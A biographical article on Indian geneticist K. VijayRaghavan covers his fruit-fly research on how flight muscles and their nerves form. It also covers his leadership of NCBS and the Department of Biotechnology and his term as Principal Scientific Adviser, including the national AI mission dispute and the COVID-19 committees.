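# K. VijayRaghavan: from fruit-fly neurobiology to Principal Scientific Adviser of India

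## Training and research: how a fly builds its muscles and nerves

Krishnaswamy VijayRaghavan (born 1954) is an Indian developmental geneticist who studies how muscles and nerves form in the fruit fly. He directed the National Centre for Biological Sciences (NCBS), the Tata Institute of Fundamental Research's biology centre in Bangalore. He was Secretary, the top official, of the Indian government's Department of Biotechnology from January 2013 to January 2018. He then served as Principal Scientific Adviser to the Government of India until April 2022. The Royal Society, the United Kingdom's academy of sciences, elected him a Fellow in 2012. He remains an emeritus professor at NCBS.

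### From chemical engineering to genetics

VijayRaghavan earned a Bachelor of Technology in chemical engineering at the Indian Institute of Technology, Kanpur, in 1975 and stayed on for a master's degree. The fuller accounts of his education, the Academy of Medical Sciences' *Professor Krishnaswamy VijayRaghavan FRS FMedSci* and the Infosys Prize's *K VijayRaghavan*, list the master's subject as biomedical engineering, though some biographies list chemical engineering.

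He next enrolled for a doctorate in bioengineering in Switzerland. There, according to the Academy of Medical Sciences, he came across an article by Obaid Siddiqi, a leading Indian molecular biologist, about studying the nervous system through genetics. He dropped the doctorate, returned to India and joined TIFR in Mumbai, where he took a PhD in molecular biology under Siddiqi. Genetics seems to have appealed to him partly as an engineer. "I found the formalism of genetics easy to grasp," he later told *Nature*.

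The order of the next few years is less clear. The Academy of Medical Sciences says he went to the Medical Research Council Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge in 1984, during his PhD. But *Prof. K. VijayRaghavan*, from the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser to the Government of India, dates the end of his doctoral work to 1983 and the start of his fellowship at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) to 1984. Both accounts can be right only if the Cambridge stay was short and fell between his doctoral work and Caltech, perhaps before TIFR had formally awarded the degree. He was a research fellow and then a senior research fellow at Caltech until 1988, when he returned to TIFR as a Reader, a faculty post. In 1991 he moved to Bangalore to help set up NCBS, and most of the work described below comes from his laboratory there.

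### Why a fly, and how muscle cells fuse

Flies are worth studying because they have so much in common with other animals. Fly and human bodies both start as a row of nearly identical segments, and a family of control genes called Hox genes determines what each segment becomes. In *Genetic analysis of sensory and motor systems*, NCBS describes the main interest of VijayRaghavan's group as how these genes make muscles, nerves and behaviour differ along the body.

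Flies are also easy to manipulate. In most of the experiments below, a researcher crosses a fly that makes a yeast protein, GAL4, in one type of cell with a fly carrying a gene that only GAL4 can switch on. The offspring switch on that gene only in the chosen cells. The gene can stop cells dividing, silence another gene, or make a faulty ("dominant-negative") protein that interferes with the normal version.

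A muscle fibre is a single giant cell with many nuclei, formed when small cells called myoblasts fuse. In the fly embryo, each fibre starts from one myoblast, the founder cell. It attracts neighbouring myoblasts, which can fuse with the founder but not with each other, and the control proteins active in the founder largely determine what kind of muscle forms. Each half-segment of the larva has about 30 simple muscles, each made of one fibre with 4 to 24 nuclei. Adult flight muscles have several fibres each, with up to 1,000 nuclei, which makes them more like mammalian skeletal muscle, according to a 2022 review of myoblast fusion in *Drosophila melanogaster*.

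Unlike the larva, the adult fly needs a way to set the number of fibres in each muscle and a way to supply enough myoblasts to fill them.

### Flight muscles on larval scaffolds

The indirect flight muscles take up most of the thorax and move the wings by deforming the body wall. Each side of the fly has six dorsal longitudinal fibres, which run from front to back, and seven dorsoventral fibres, which run from top to bottom in groups of three, two and two. In 1991, VijayRaghavan described how these muscles form, working with Joyce Fernandes and the developmental biologist Michael Bate.

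When the larva turns into a pupa, all but three of the thoracic muscles on each side break down. Myoblasts migrate in from the wing disc, a pouch of larval tissue that will become the wing and part of the back, and settle on the surviving muscles. About 13 hours after the pupal case forms, these muscles begin to split lengthwise. By 16 or 17 hours there are six, and more myoblasts fuse with them to make the six dorsal longitudinal fibres. The dorsoventral fibres form during the same period with no larval muscle underneath. By 24 hours both sets are in place.

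Working later in another laboratory, Fernandes tested whether the surviving larval muscles matter or are just where the myoblasts happen to land. She destroyed the muscles with a laser, singly and in combination. Dorsal longitudinal muscles still formed, but the number of fibres was no longer properly controlled.

VijayRaghavan's laboratory ran the converse experiment in 1998, removing the myoblasts and leaving the scaffolds. The researchers used GAL4 to make the larva's myoblasts produce p21, a human protein that halts cell division, so very few were left by the end of larval life. The three larval muscles still escaped destruction, and the nerves attached to them went through their first changes normally. But at 16 hours the muscles had not split, and soon afterwards they degenerated. Together with the laser result, this suggests that flight muscle can form without a scaffold, though with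 the wrong number of fibres, but not without myoblasts.

The same study was less conclusive about which genes drive the splitting. In flies whose muscle tissue lacked a protein called Erect wing, myoblasts reached the scaffolds and fused with them, but their nuclei did not line up in the usual two columns and the muscles did not split. A second strain with the same mutation but a different genetic background split its muscles normally. The flight muscles later degenerated in both strains, so Erect wing clearly matters for their survival, but its part in the splitting depends on the fly's other genes. A different laboratory got a clearer result with Twist, a protein that marks immature myoblasts. In *twist is required for muscle template splitting*, flies with reduced Twist formed three pairs of dorsal longitudinal fibres instead of the normal six, and they needed the protein only late in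 larval life, just before the split.

### One founder cell for each fibre

The dorsoventral fibres have no scaffold to set their number. VijayRaghavan's group, working with Bate, studied how it is set in *Founder myoblasts and fibre number during adult myogenesis* (2004). They used flies in which any cell that switches on the gene *dumbfounded* also makes an enzyme that researchers can stain. In the embryo only founder cells switch on this gene, whose protein sits in the cell membrane and attracts other myoblasts.

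Seven hours after the pupal case formed, single stained cells were present where the dorsoventral fibres would appear, in groups of three, two and two that matched the fibre counts. The abdomen showed the same pattern, with one stained cell at the site of each future fibre before fusion began.

The match in numbers was only a correlation, so the group tested whether these cells start the fibres by interfering with fusion. They made the adult myoblasts produce a faulty form of Rac1, a protein involved in fusing. The stained cells still appeared in the right number at the right places. In the side muscles of the abdomen, where the block was most severe, each one stretched out alone into a thin fibre with a single nucleus, while unfused myoblasts gathered around it, made some muscle protein and developed no further. In the thorax, some fusion went ahead, and the dorsoventral muscles had the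 normal number of fibres but were thin, with fewer nuclei than usual. Founder cells therefore determine how many fibres form, and the myoblasts that fuse with them provide most of each fibre's bulk.

The group was surprised to find that the three larval scaffolds of the dorsal longitudinal muscles also switched on *dumbfounded*. The stained nuclei were large, which showed that they belonged to the old larval muscle, not to the new myoblasts. The two sets of flight muscle therefore have more in common than their anatomy suggests. A scaffold appears to act as an oversized founder, attracting myoblasts with the same protein.

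In the embryo, Notch, a receptor on the cell surface, determines which of many similar myoblasts become founders. A future founder activates Notch in the cells around it, which stops them from becoming founders as well, and an embryo with too little Notch makes too many founders. The 2004 experiments are strong evidence that adults do not use the same mechanism. The group weakened Notch signalling with a faulty Notch, with truncated forms of a partner protein, and with a heat-sensitive Notch that they switched off for between two and eight hours, but the number of founders did not change. The treatments had evidently worked, because all of them lowered Twist, a known effect of losing Notch.

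Awkwardly, forcing Notch to stay on abolished the founders of the dorsoventral muscles, as the embryonic mechanism would predict. The group proposed that active Notch keeps Twist high, and that a myoblast has to lose Twist before it can become a founder. To test this, they forced Twist alone to stay on, and the founders disappeared again.

A year later, Dutta, Shaw and colleagues (2005), in *Drosophila Heartless Acts with Heartbroken/Dof in Muscle Founder Differentiation*, traced the choice of founders in the abdomen to Heartless, a receptor for a growth factor. According to a plain-language summary published alongside the paper, *A Signaling Pathway at the Heart of Muscle Development* (2005), lowering Heartless in the myoblasts reduced the number of founders and raising it produced more. But every adult myoblast in the abdomen carries Heartless, so the receptor alone cannot determine which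 ones become founders. Dutta and colleagues suggest that two other proteins, Heartbroken and Sprouty, determine where and when it becomes active. Their evidence comes from the abdomen and does not show how the founders of the flight muscles are chosen in the thorax.

### Where the myoblasts come from

Hox genes affect the supply of myoblasts. The second segment of the thorax carries the wings and the large flight muscles, and the third carries small balancing organs called halteres. The Hox gene *Ultrabithorax* causes this difference, and a fly that lacks its activity in the third segment grows a second pair of wings. Fernandes, Celniker and colleagues (1994), in *Muscle development in the four-winged Drosophila*, used such flies to study the gene's role in muscle, which geneticists understood much less well than its role in the skin. Co-author Edward B. Lewis, a Caltech geneticist, shared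 a Nobel Prize the following year for his work on Hox genes.

Studies of the four-winged fly suggested that the skin of the wing disc is a key influence on how much the neighbouring myoblasts multiply. Twenty years later, Gunage, Reichert and VijayRaghavan worked out how this influence operates in *Identification of a new stem cell population that generates Drosophila flight muscles* (2014). Heinrich Reichert, a biologist at the University of Basel, also collaborated on the next study.

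Each thoracic segment of the embryo sets aside about 10 muscle precursors, whether or not it will carry large flight muscles. Gunage and colleagues counted the ones on the wing disc as the larva grew:

| Hours after egg laying | Precursors and myoblasts on the wing disc |
|---|---|
| 24 | 10 (±2) |
| 72 | 250 (±15) |
| 144 | 2,500 (±90) |

To find out what kind of division produced these numbers, they used a labelling method in which a brief heat shock marks one daughter of a dividing cell green and the other red, along with all their descendants. In the first two larval stages, the green and red families were equal in size, with 136 cells each in one case. From the start of the third stage they were unequal, with one large cell in one family and up to about 10 small cells in the other. The pattern held in all 10 early and 12 late families the researchers examined.

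They read this as a change in how the precursors divide. At first each precursor divides into two more precursors, both touching the skin of the disc. Later the plane of division tilts, so that one daughter stays against the skin and keeps dividing while the other ends up further out and becomes a myoblast. Because they renew themselves while producing specialised offspring, the precursors are stem cells, which nobody had identified them as before.

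The skin supplies the signals for both phases. It makes Serrate, a protein that activates Notch in the adjacent precursors. Silencing Notch in the precursors halved the number of dividing cells, an overactive Notch roughly doubled it, and silencing Serrate in the skin more than halved it. In the third larval stage, the skin near the precursors also begins to make a signal called Wingless, which induces them to produce Numb, a protein that breaks down Notch. Silencing Numb made third-stage larvae go back to producing equal families. Removing Wingless eliminated Numb from the precursors, and blocking their response to Wingless kept the plane of division from tilting.

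Notch plays a large part in making flight muscle because it controls the number of myoblasts, although it does not select the founders among them in the adult fly.

### Cells held back for repair

In vertebrates a few stem cells, called satellite cells, remain on the surface of each muscle fibre and multiply after an injury. Chaturvedi, Reichert and colleagues first reported such cells in the fruit fly in 2017, in *Identification and functional characterization of muscle satellite cells in Drosophila*. They found them in the dorsal longitudinal muscles, where an adult fibre had on average about 700 nuclei inside it and 20 small unfused cells on its surface. Electron microscopy showed these cells wedged between the fibre's membrane and its outer sheath, where vertebrate satellite cells also sit. Genetic labelling traced them to the wing-disc stem cells.

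The team then stabbed flight muscles with a fine needle, taking care to damage only one or two fibres. Wounds that were obvious after two days had nearly closed after ten. Within 24 hours the number of satellite cells had about doubled, and after a week some of their labelled descendants lay inside the damaged fibres. The injured muscle made four times as much Delta, another protein that activates Notch. When the team silenced Delta in the muscle, or Notch in cells of the muscle lineage, far fewer satellite cells divided.

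The Delta and Notch experiments do not show how much these cells contribute to healing, because they counted dividing cells 12 hours after the injury and did not measure whether the wound closed. Chaturvedi and colleagues wrote only that fusion of the new cells may contribute to repair.

Later studies have supported the existence of these cells. Boukhatmi's 2021 review, *Drosophila, an Integrative Model to Study the Features of Muscle Stem Cells*, described them as adult muscle stem cells with characteristics similar to those of vertebrates. In January 2026, Mitchell-Gee, Hoff and colleagues reported in *The Drosophila Him gene is essential for adult muscle function* that the cells switch on a gene called *Him*. It was only the second known marker for them, after the one Chaturvedi and colleagues had used. In flies with a mutated *Him*, the number of these stem cells fell with age. The team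 worked in Britain and the United States, independently of VijayRaghavan's group.

### Nerves, movement and smell

The fly rebuilds its flight muscles and their nerves together. Fernandes and VijayRaghavan (1993), in *The development of indirect flight muscle innervation in Drosophila melanogaster*, found that the fly reuses its larval nerves. One is remodelled and supplies the dorsal longitudinal muscles and two of the three dorsoventral groups, and a second supplies the remaining group. The old nerve endings withdraw from the larval scaffolds, and new branches grow as the scaffolds split and myoblasts fuse with them.

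That timing led VijayRaghavan's group to suspect that the nerve might signal the muscle to split. The 1998 experiment weakened the idea, since the scaffolds failed to split without myoblasts even though the early changes in the nerves were normal. Fernandes and the neurobiologist Haig Keshishian showed that the other set, the dorsoventral muscles, never develops without nerves. The dorsal longitudinal muscles also fail to form if both nerve and scaffold are missing.

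His laboratory also studied the tendons that muscles pull on. In a project that NCBS describes in *Signalling mechanisms of tissue morphogenesis*, it silenced genes across the genome in developing tendon cells and picked out 24 that seemed to matter. It also found that muscle and tendon separate in the pupa when tendon cells lack *tango1*, a gene involved in secreting proteins. A collaboration with Julie Saba, of the Children's Hospital Oakland Research Institute in California, linked missing flight muscles to a fault in the enzyme that breaks down a signalling fat.

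VijayRaghavan's wider aim was to understand how this wiring produces behaviour. The Infosys Prize credits him with helping to define how Hox genes direct the connections between nerves and muscles and, through them, simple movements. He did much of his work on the circuits behind movement and smell with the neurobiologist Mani Ramaswami. They studied how a circuit keeps its activity stable yet changes with experience.

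He still studies movement. According to the Royal Society's *Professor Krishnaswamy VijayRaghavan FMedSci FRS*, he is currently investigating how networks of nerve cells form during development and come to produce coordinated movement. In July 2025, three years after he left government, the journal *Current Biology* published an interview with him, *K. VijayRaghavan*, which introduced him as a researcher on the development of muscles and the nervous system.

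## Running NCBS and the Department of Biotechnology, 1991 to 2018

### Eight years to get a lease

When VijayRaghavan moved to Bangalore in 1991, NCBS had leased land but had no buildings. Siddiqi and Vidyanand Nanjundiah, a colleague at TIFR, had proposed a separate biology centre eight years earlier, in September 1983. TIFR had developed around physics and mathematics, and its biologists were short of laboratory space. According to *Identity*, part of an online history of the centre by Archives at NCBS, opponents objected that it would duplicate existing work. TIFR was also seeking money for several other expensive projects, including a giant radio telescope. Its requests totalled about 500 million rupees, against an annual budget of 80 to 100 million. The Planning Commission, which assessed such plans for the government, approved the centre in July 1985. VijayRaghavan later complained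 of an "extraordinary absence of institutional dynamism" in that decade.

Finding a site took almost six more years, as Archives at NCBS's *Institution Building* recounts. TIFR could have had plenty of land in Maharashtra, but the biologists wanted Bangalore. The Karnataka state government was reluctant to give new land to outside institutions, so TIFR looked for space on another institution's campus. In June 1989 its council approved a site at Bangalore's University of Agricultural Sciences and began to allow hiring, but nobody had signed a lease. By the middle of 1990 Jayant Udgaonkar, a protein biochemist who had an offer to join, doubted that the centre would ever open and wrote to TIFR's director. The university and TIFR signed the lease on 8 February 1991, and the Department of Atomic Energy sanctioned the centre that October.

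The site was about 20 acres of barren ground. The first resident architect, U. B. Poornima, remembered seeing only snakes there in 1994, The Hindu reported. The biologists worked at TIFR's outpost on the campus of the Indian Institute of Science until about 1998. Poornima recalled that they took time away from research to join in every stage of the building work, which she thought unusual for a government institution.

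VijayRaghavan was one of the small group that founded NCBS, and accounts that call him instrumental in setting it up are fair. But the idea came from Siddiqi and Nanjundiah, and Shaastra's *The building blocks of biology* (2022) credits Siddiqi with the negotiations.

The date he succeeded Siddiqi as director is uncertain. The Academy of Medical Sciences gives 1996, which fits Shaastra's statement that Siddiqi held the post for four years, if his term began in 1992. *VijayRaghavan Krishnaswamy*, a curriculum vitae from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, where he has sat on the board of governors, gives January 1998. The centre's archive also gives 1998, so the later date looks more likely. He remained director until December 2012.

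### Hiring people before fields

NCBS tried to hire the best scientist it could find, whatever the field, and then let that person choose what to work on. The faculty drafted a list of possible research areas in September 1992 but renamed areas to suit the people who came. "Immunology" became "Biology of infectious diseases" and, by 2000, "Cellular organization and signalling".

Recruiting people was hard at first. In the early 1990s Siddiqi and VijayRaghavan each approached Satyajit Mayor, a cell biologist doing postdoctoral work in New York, and asked what he would need. Mayor wanted a good place to grow cells and a good microscope with a camera. According to *Growth*, by Archives at NCBS, VijayRaghavan promised him the best, and Mayor did not believe it but came anyway. Shaastra describes him and his students studying the cell membrane with equipment they had improvised, so what he got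 may have fallen short of the promise. Mayor later succeeded VijayRaghavan as director.

Upinder Bhalla had this freedom when he arrived in early 1996 to build computer models of the chemical reactions inside nerve cells, which nobody else at NCBS was doing. For several years he had little to publish and doubted where the work was going. In 1999, he and Ravi Iyengar, his former adviser in New York, published simulations in *Science* showing that a feedback loop could make a network of reactions settle into either of two stable states, and so could in principle store a memory. Archives at NCBS's *Research* presents this as a reward for patience, but it is one success chosen in hindsight and doesn't show how often the same patience produced nothing.

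The freedom came with conditions. In NCBS's *Director's Message (2001-2003)*, VijayRaghavan wrote that the centre gave new faculty generous start-up money but expected them to win substantial outside funding after five years. They also had to pass a tenure review, which he called tough and fair. He planned to add only one faculty member about every eighteen months. Udgaonkar, as dean, barred the centre's former students from faculty posts because he had seen too much inbreeding elsewhere. The rule was unpopular at first.

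This model depended on two sources of money. TIFR paid for almost all the buildings and salaries and about half the research costs, much of that for large shared equipment. The scientists raised the rest from government agencies, international organisations and foundations. VijayRaghavan wanted donations and industrial money as well. In NCBS's *Director's Message (1999-2000)* he argued that money from any funder comes with restrictions, so a centre with many funders has more freedom than a centre with few. When Reliance Industries, a large Indian conglomerate, showed interest in investing in biotechnology and bioinformatics tools around 2000, faculty members expressed a wide range of views on industrial money at a meeting that April.

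### An outside review, and what changed

VijayRaghavan guessed in the 2001–2003 message that NCBS could have done one and a half times to twice as well, given the talent of its students and faculty. He blamed too few visitors and meetings and too little collaboration, and he wanted a scheme to bring in young investigators. He also announced an external review.

Five reviewers led by P. Balaram of the Indian Institute of Science visited NCBS for three days in October 2003. In NCBS's *Review Committee Report* (2003), they judged the centre comparable to biology departments in major universities around the world. This is good evidence but not entirely independent, since all five sat on the centre's Management Board as external members. They assessed the institution as a whole, not individual research.

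The committee thought hiring was the biggest problem. Most recruits were Indian scientists who had trained abroad, and the committee wanted NCBS to find them early, perhaps before they left India, because advertising in journals was not enough. It suggested one new appointment a year, somewhat faster than VijayRaghavan had planned. It also said that students needed a proper curriculum in the basics and that purchase orders took too long. Finally, it asked TIFR to give NCBS full control of its administration and finances, under the Management Board, because the two institutions were duplicating each other's oversight.

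One recommendation matched VijayRaghavan's own plan. The reviewers proposed posts of five to seven years for young scientists, who would run independent projects and then join the faculty or move to another Indian institution. NCBS had started a Young Investigator Programme with three people by the time of its *Director's Message (2004-2005)*. By 2006–07, Mukund Thattai had joined the NCBS faculty, V. Sriram had joined TIFR's biology department in Mumbai, and Kaustubh Rau had left for a start-up company. These outcomes were roughly what the reviewers had hoped for, although three people are too few to judge the programme by.

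VijayRaghavan counted the tenure system among the centre's core strengths, and he disliked judging science by numbers. In his last director's note, in the centre's report for 2010 to 2012, he complained that people cared too much about where a paper appeared and too little about what it contained. He wrote that NCBS was proof that an institution could resist such pressures (NCBS 2012). But younger faculty who spoke to the archive around the centre's 25th anniversary in 2016, after he had left, described tenure as a cloud over everyone. "Nobody knows what they're looking for," one of them said, and the only known requirement was to publish, and publish well.

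### Small by choice

NCBS had reached about half its intended faculty size by 2004–05, and had about 25 research groups in 2006–07. When it celebrated its twentieth anniversary in January 2012, it had about 30 investigators and more than 200 researchers of various kinds. *Major Institutes and Universities conducting life science research in India*, a table from about 2009, lists the centre alongside others, with figures supplied by directors or faculty at each institution.

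| Institution | Faculty | Women among faculty | PhD students | Postdocs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCBS, Bangalore | 25 | 8 | 110 | 14 |
| TIFR Department of Biological Sciences, Mumbai | 16 | 5 | 46 | 5 |
| National Institute of Immunology, New Delhi | 47 | 11 | 130 | 30 |
| Centre for Cellular and Molecular Biology, Hyderabad | 53 | 9 | 150 | 20 |
| Indian Institute of Science, biological sciences | 57 | 15 | 305 | 55 |

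NCBS had about half as many faculty as the centre in Hyderabad, but more PhD students per faculty member. It had struggled to attract students in its early years, when Bangalore had much better-known places to study. By about 2016 it was receiving up to 10,000 applications in some years and accepting fewer than one in a hundred.

NCBS's small size worried VijayRaghavan more as Indian science expanded. In its *Director's Message (2008-2009)*, he counted about 50 new institutions, each needing about 200 good faculty members. He thought the best of these institutions would overtake older ones that had become skilled at explaining why something would not work. He proposed recruiting more widely abroad, keeping young researchers moving through the new laboratories, and taking on harder questions, especially in theory, human biology and ecology. He also warned that the generous funding might not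 last.

### A master's degree in wildlife biology

The founders had planned from the start to add ecology later. NCBS took the first formal step in December 1999, when it agreed with the Centre for Wildlife Studies and the National Institute of Advanced Studies to start a master's course in wildlife biology. The course was unusual for a centre full of molecular biologists. The Academy of Medical Sciences says VijayRaghavan was one of only a few professors to support it, and describes it as one of the centre's most successful courses.

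Teaching began in 2003, according to the archive. At about the same time, NCBS started hiring in ecology and evolution. Uma Ramakrishnan, who studies the genetic heritage of South Asia, came first, followed by Mahesh Sankaran, who works on savannas in Africa and India. The course therefore helped to create a research group in a field that had been an item on a 1992 list.

The best figures on the course's results come from one of its partners, the Wildlife Conservation Society's India programme. Srivastava, in *WCS India Program congratulates Professor K VijayRaghavan Principal Scientific Advisor GoI*, wrote in 2018 that the course had taken 88 master's students, who had published 65 papers from their theses and 150 more after graduating. Fifteen had finished PhDs and 24 were working towards one. She dates the course's start to 2004 and thanks VijayRaghavan for supporting it as director and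 later as Secretary of the Department of Biotechnology. A congratulatory letter is bound to be generous, but this one agrees with the Academy's account of his support, and the student numbers suggest that his minority view was right.

### inStem and C-CAMP

The other large change on the campus began with stem-cell research, which the 2003 reviewers had listed among several subjects in which NCBS might become internationally known. Within two years NCBS had two collaborations funded by DBT. It was working with the Christian Medical College in Vellore on regenerative medicine, mainly using stem cells from bone marrow, and with a neighbouring research centre on a stem-cell resource and training facility.

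DBT then decided to build its own institute next to NCBS. VijayRaghavan wrote in NCBS's *Director's Message (2006-2007)* that the department had asked his centre to house and guide the institute while it got started. He saw a chance to share equipment and ideas and to gather far more good biologists in one place than NCBS could employ. DBT was also keen for the institute to host satellite centres in other subjects. He acknowledged the risk that a small centre would take on too much, but thought ignoring the opportunity was just as dangerous.

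The Institute for Stem Cell Science and Regenerative Medicine, or inStem, formally opened in 2009 as an autonomous institute of the Department of Biotechnology. According to the department's *Applications/Nominations are invited for the post of Director*, its purpose is collaborative research on major questions about stem cells and regeneration that are relevant to disease. The Centre for Stem Cell Research in Vellore is inStem's clinical unit. In 2013 inStem's building was still under construction, and many of its scientists were working in NCBS laboratories.

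The Centre for Cellular and Molecular Platforms, or C-CAMP, houses and supports new biotechnology companies and lets researchers from elsewhere in India and abroad use the campus's expensive shared equipment, according to NCBS's *Director's Message (2018-2019)*. NCBS had tried something similar on a small scale in the 1990s. Villoo Patell joined NCBS after her PhD to work on agriculture, gradually expanded her group and turned it into a company, Avesthagen.

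VijayRaghavan's share of the credit for this is harder to establish. BioSpectrum's *Prof. K VijayRaghavan appointed as the DBT secretary* (2013) credits him "along with others" for the cluster of three institutions, and a headline in inStem's *News* describes him as inStem's director when he received the Padma Shri, a national honour, in January 2013. Gupta's *A lifeline for Indian science* credits Ramaswamy Subramanian, a researcher who came from the United States in 2009, with setting up both inStem and C-CAMP. Gupta calls Subramanian's ten years there a mixed bag, despite the institute's scientific achievements. These accounts are compatible if VijayRaghavan negotiated the arrangement and held overall charge while Subramanian did most of the work of setting up the two institutions. The proposal for inStem came from DBT, several years before VijayRaghavan went to work there.

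### At the Department of Biotechnology

As Secretary of DBT from January 2013 to January 2018, VijayRaghavan worked under a minister. He kept his post at NCBS and went to Delhi on loan, while Mayor took over as director. Mayor wrote in NCBS's *Director's Message (2012-2013)* that VijayRaghavan appeared to be thriving in a high-pressure job.

VijayRaghavan took over DBT from Maharaj K. Bhan, a paediatrician who had led it for seven years and had already changed it a good deal. Bhan had broadened its work from biology to engineering, agriculture and product development, and had encouraged unusual collaborations, according to the Fogarty International Center's *India research agency transitions to new director* (2013). The Fogarty centre is part of the US National Institutes of Health, and its director, Roger Glass, had worked with Bhan for more than twenty years on rotavirus, which causes severe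 diarrhoea in young children. DBT had also taken part in that research and decided to build inStem before VijayRaghavan took over.

Under him, the department extended the stem-cell work he had helped start in Bangalore. In January 2016 the campus announced a programme funded by the department and the Pratiksha Trust, a private charity. NCBS, inStem and the National Institute of Mental Health and Neurosciences, also in Bangalore, would use stem cells to study mental illnesses such as schizophrenia. In a second part, inStem and the Christian Medical College would develop gene therapy and other methods against inherited blood disorders such as sickle cell disease, which is common in India.

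VijayRaghavan thus headed the department that was paying for research on the campus he had run, where he was still a professor. Such overlap is hard to avoid when a government picks a working scientist to run a funding agency. The grant is evidence that DBT supported the programme during his tenure, but not that he chose it himself.

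## Principal Scientific Adviser, 2018 to 2022

### An adviser without a ministry

VijayRaghavan became Principal Scientific Adviser (PSA) on 3 April 2018, two months after leaving DBT. The government had created the post in November 1999 to advise the prime minister and cabinet on science and technology, according to *About Office of PSA*. A. P. J. Abdul Kalam, a missile engineer who later became President of India, was the first PSA. Rajagopala Chidambaram, a former chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, took over in 2001 and stayed for more than 16 years.

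The PSA advises and coordinates, while ministries control the budgets and make most of the decisions. According to the government's India Science, Technology and Innovation portal, the office draws up programmes that involve several ministries and oversees how the ministries carry them out. It spends its own research money on small grants for projects that no single department covers. VijayRaghavan had been able to fund research directly at DBT, but as PSA he mostly had to persuade others to fund it.

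He also had a lower rank than either predecessor. Kalam ranked as a cabinet minister and Chidambaram as a minister of state, but VijayRaghavan had the rank of secretary, the same as the department heads he was supposed to coordinate. The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, argued in April 2022 that this had reduced the office to one more scientific department.

In August 2018 the government moved the office under the Cabinet Secretariat and set up the Prime Minister's Science, Technology and Innovation Advisory Council (PM-STIAC), with VijayRaghavan as chairman. An earlier council had lapsed after Narendra Modi became prime minister in 2014, as Down To Earth's *How the topmost scientific advisory body gradually slipped into oblivion* recounts. The Tribune found it unclear whether the PSA's office or the new council advised the prime minister, because under the government's order the office would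 service the council, while the office said the council was there to help it. The newspaper also complained that the office spent its time on exhibitions and publicity and had not even fixed late payments to research fellows. Its criticism did not mention the pandemic, which had taken up half of VijayRaghavan's term.

### Nine missions

PM-STIAC met four times between October 2018 and January 2019 and settled on nine national missions, each with a ministry in the lead, according to the Embassy of India, Tokyo's *Prime Minister's Science, Technology and Innovation Advisory Council (PM-STIAC) Missions*. They covered:

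- natural language translation
- electric vehicles
- artificial intelligence
- biodiversity
- quantum technology
- bioscience for human health
- turning waste into wealth
- deep-ocean exploration
- AGNIi, a programme to speed up the growth of Indian innovations

The government announced the nine science and technology missions on 6 March 2019. VijayRaghavan said all nine were meant to provide the collaboration and focus needed to solve complex problems in a reasonable time, according to *Prof. K. VijayRaghavan explains nine science and technology missions* (2019) from ABLE, an association of Indian biotechnology companies.

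None of this came with money, so a lead ministry still had to write a proposal and get it through the finance committees and the cabinet. The cabinet approved a deep-ocean mission under the Ministry of Earth Sciences in June 2021, while VijayRaghavan was in office, and a quantum mission under the Department of Science and Technology in April 2023, a year after he left. The AI mission took longer because two parts of the government wanted to run it.

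### Who should run the AI programme

In his 2018–19 budget speech, the finance minister had asked NITI Aayog, the government's planning body and think tank, to set up a national AI programme. NITI Aayog responded with its *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*. By late 2019 the government's Expenditure Finance Committee had cleared a budget of 70 billion rupees, then almost a billion dollars, for NITI Aayog, which planned five centres of research excellence, 20 centres for applying AI, and a cloud computing platform called AIRAWAT. Meanwhile, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) had sent the same committee a separate 4-billion-rupee proposal for its own national AI centre and trial projects in health and education.

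The government asked VijayRaghavan to resolve this. He chaired a committee of NITI Aayog's chief executive and the secretaries of MeitY and the Department of Science and Technology, according to *Indian government intervenes in battle over AI roles* (Hunt, 2019). Its job was to find duplicated work and say which agency should do what. A senior NITI Aayog official denied any tension.

Officials said in 2020 that MeitY would run the mission and NITI Aayog would help with planning, according to Communications Today's *MeitY to implement AI mission, while Niti Aayog will help in planning*. MeitY then had to write a new proposal, with a budget close to the one NITI Aayog had already cleared. Both reports rely on unnamed officials, and neither explains what the committee recommended or why. This division of work fits NITI Aayog's usual role, since it runs very few programmes itself.

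The cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, five years after VijayRaghavan presented the idea and nearly two years after he left the post. It had a budget of about 104 billion rupees over five years, partly for a shared pool of 10,000 processors. In 2024–25 the mission spent only 192 million rupees, about 11 per cent of that year's revised estimate, according to the news site ThePrint. For 2026–27 MeitY asked for 20 billion rupees and got 10 billion.

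### A research foundation and a draft policy

The government announced a National Research Foundation in 2019, and VijayRaghavan's office helped to plan it. In August 2023, Parliament passed the law that set it up as the Anusandhan National Research Foundation. The government hoped that the foundation would spend 500 billion rupees over five years, most of it from private sources. The law makes the PSA chairman of the foundation's executive council, which gives VijayRaghavan's successor a say over research grants that VijayRaghavan never had.

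The draft Science, Technology and Innovation Policy, published at the end of December 2020, made less progress. The Tribune called it the only recent achievement in science policy and credited the Department of Science and Technology, not the PSA or his council, although the department and the PSA's office had started the work together. The policy was still a draft when VijayRaghavan left.

### His place in the COVID-19 response

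On 19 March 2020, less than a week before India's national lockdown, the government formed a Science and Technology Empowered Committee. VijayRaghavan chaired it jointly with Vinod Paul, the NITI Aayog member responsible for health. Its other members included the secretaries of the main science departments, the drug regulator, and the heads of the military research agency DRDO and the Indian Council of Medical Research (ICMR). A government statement reproduced in Indian Bureaucracy's *Media Brief* said the committee would coordinate these bodies and make quick decisions on research and its use. On paper, this gave VijayRaghavan more power than a PSA normally has.

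The committee dealt with testing first. It reported a memorandum that let research institutes assess their own laboratories and prepare them to test for the virus. ICMR soon approved four laboratories, two in Thiruvananthapuram and one each in Hyderabad and Mumbai. The committee could help add laboratories, but the health ministry and ICMR still set the priorities for testing.

It also set up a task force on using existing drugs against COVID-19, and began work on modelling the disease's spread and on making test kits and ventilators in India. Its statement came with a manual on homemade masks.

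On 29 March the government set up 11 more "empowered groups" to deal with matters such as hospitals and essential supplies, according to the Press Information Bureau, the government's press office. Having so many bodies made it hard for outsiders to tell who had given what advice, which became a common complaint in 2021.

### Vaccines

In April 2020 the government created a task force to speed up and track vaccine development. VijayRaghavan and Paul also led this task force, according to NDTV's *New Task Force For COVID-19 Drug Testing, Vaccine* (2020). In August a separate expert group, headed by Paul, took over planning the vaccinations, including whom to vaccinate first and how many doses to buy. VijayRaghavan therefore had a larger formal role in developing vaccines than in distributing them.

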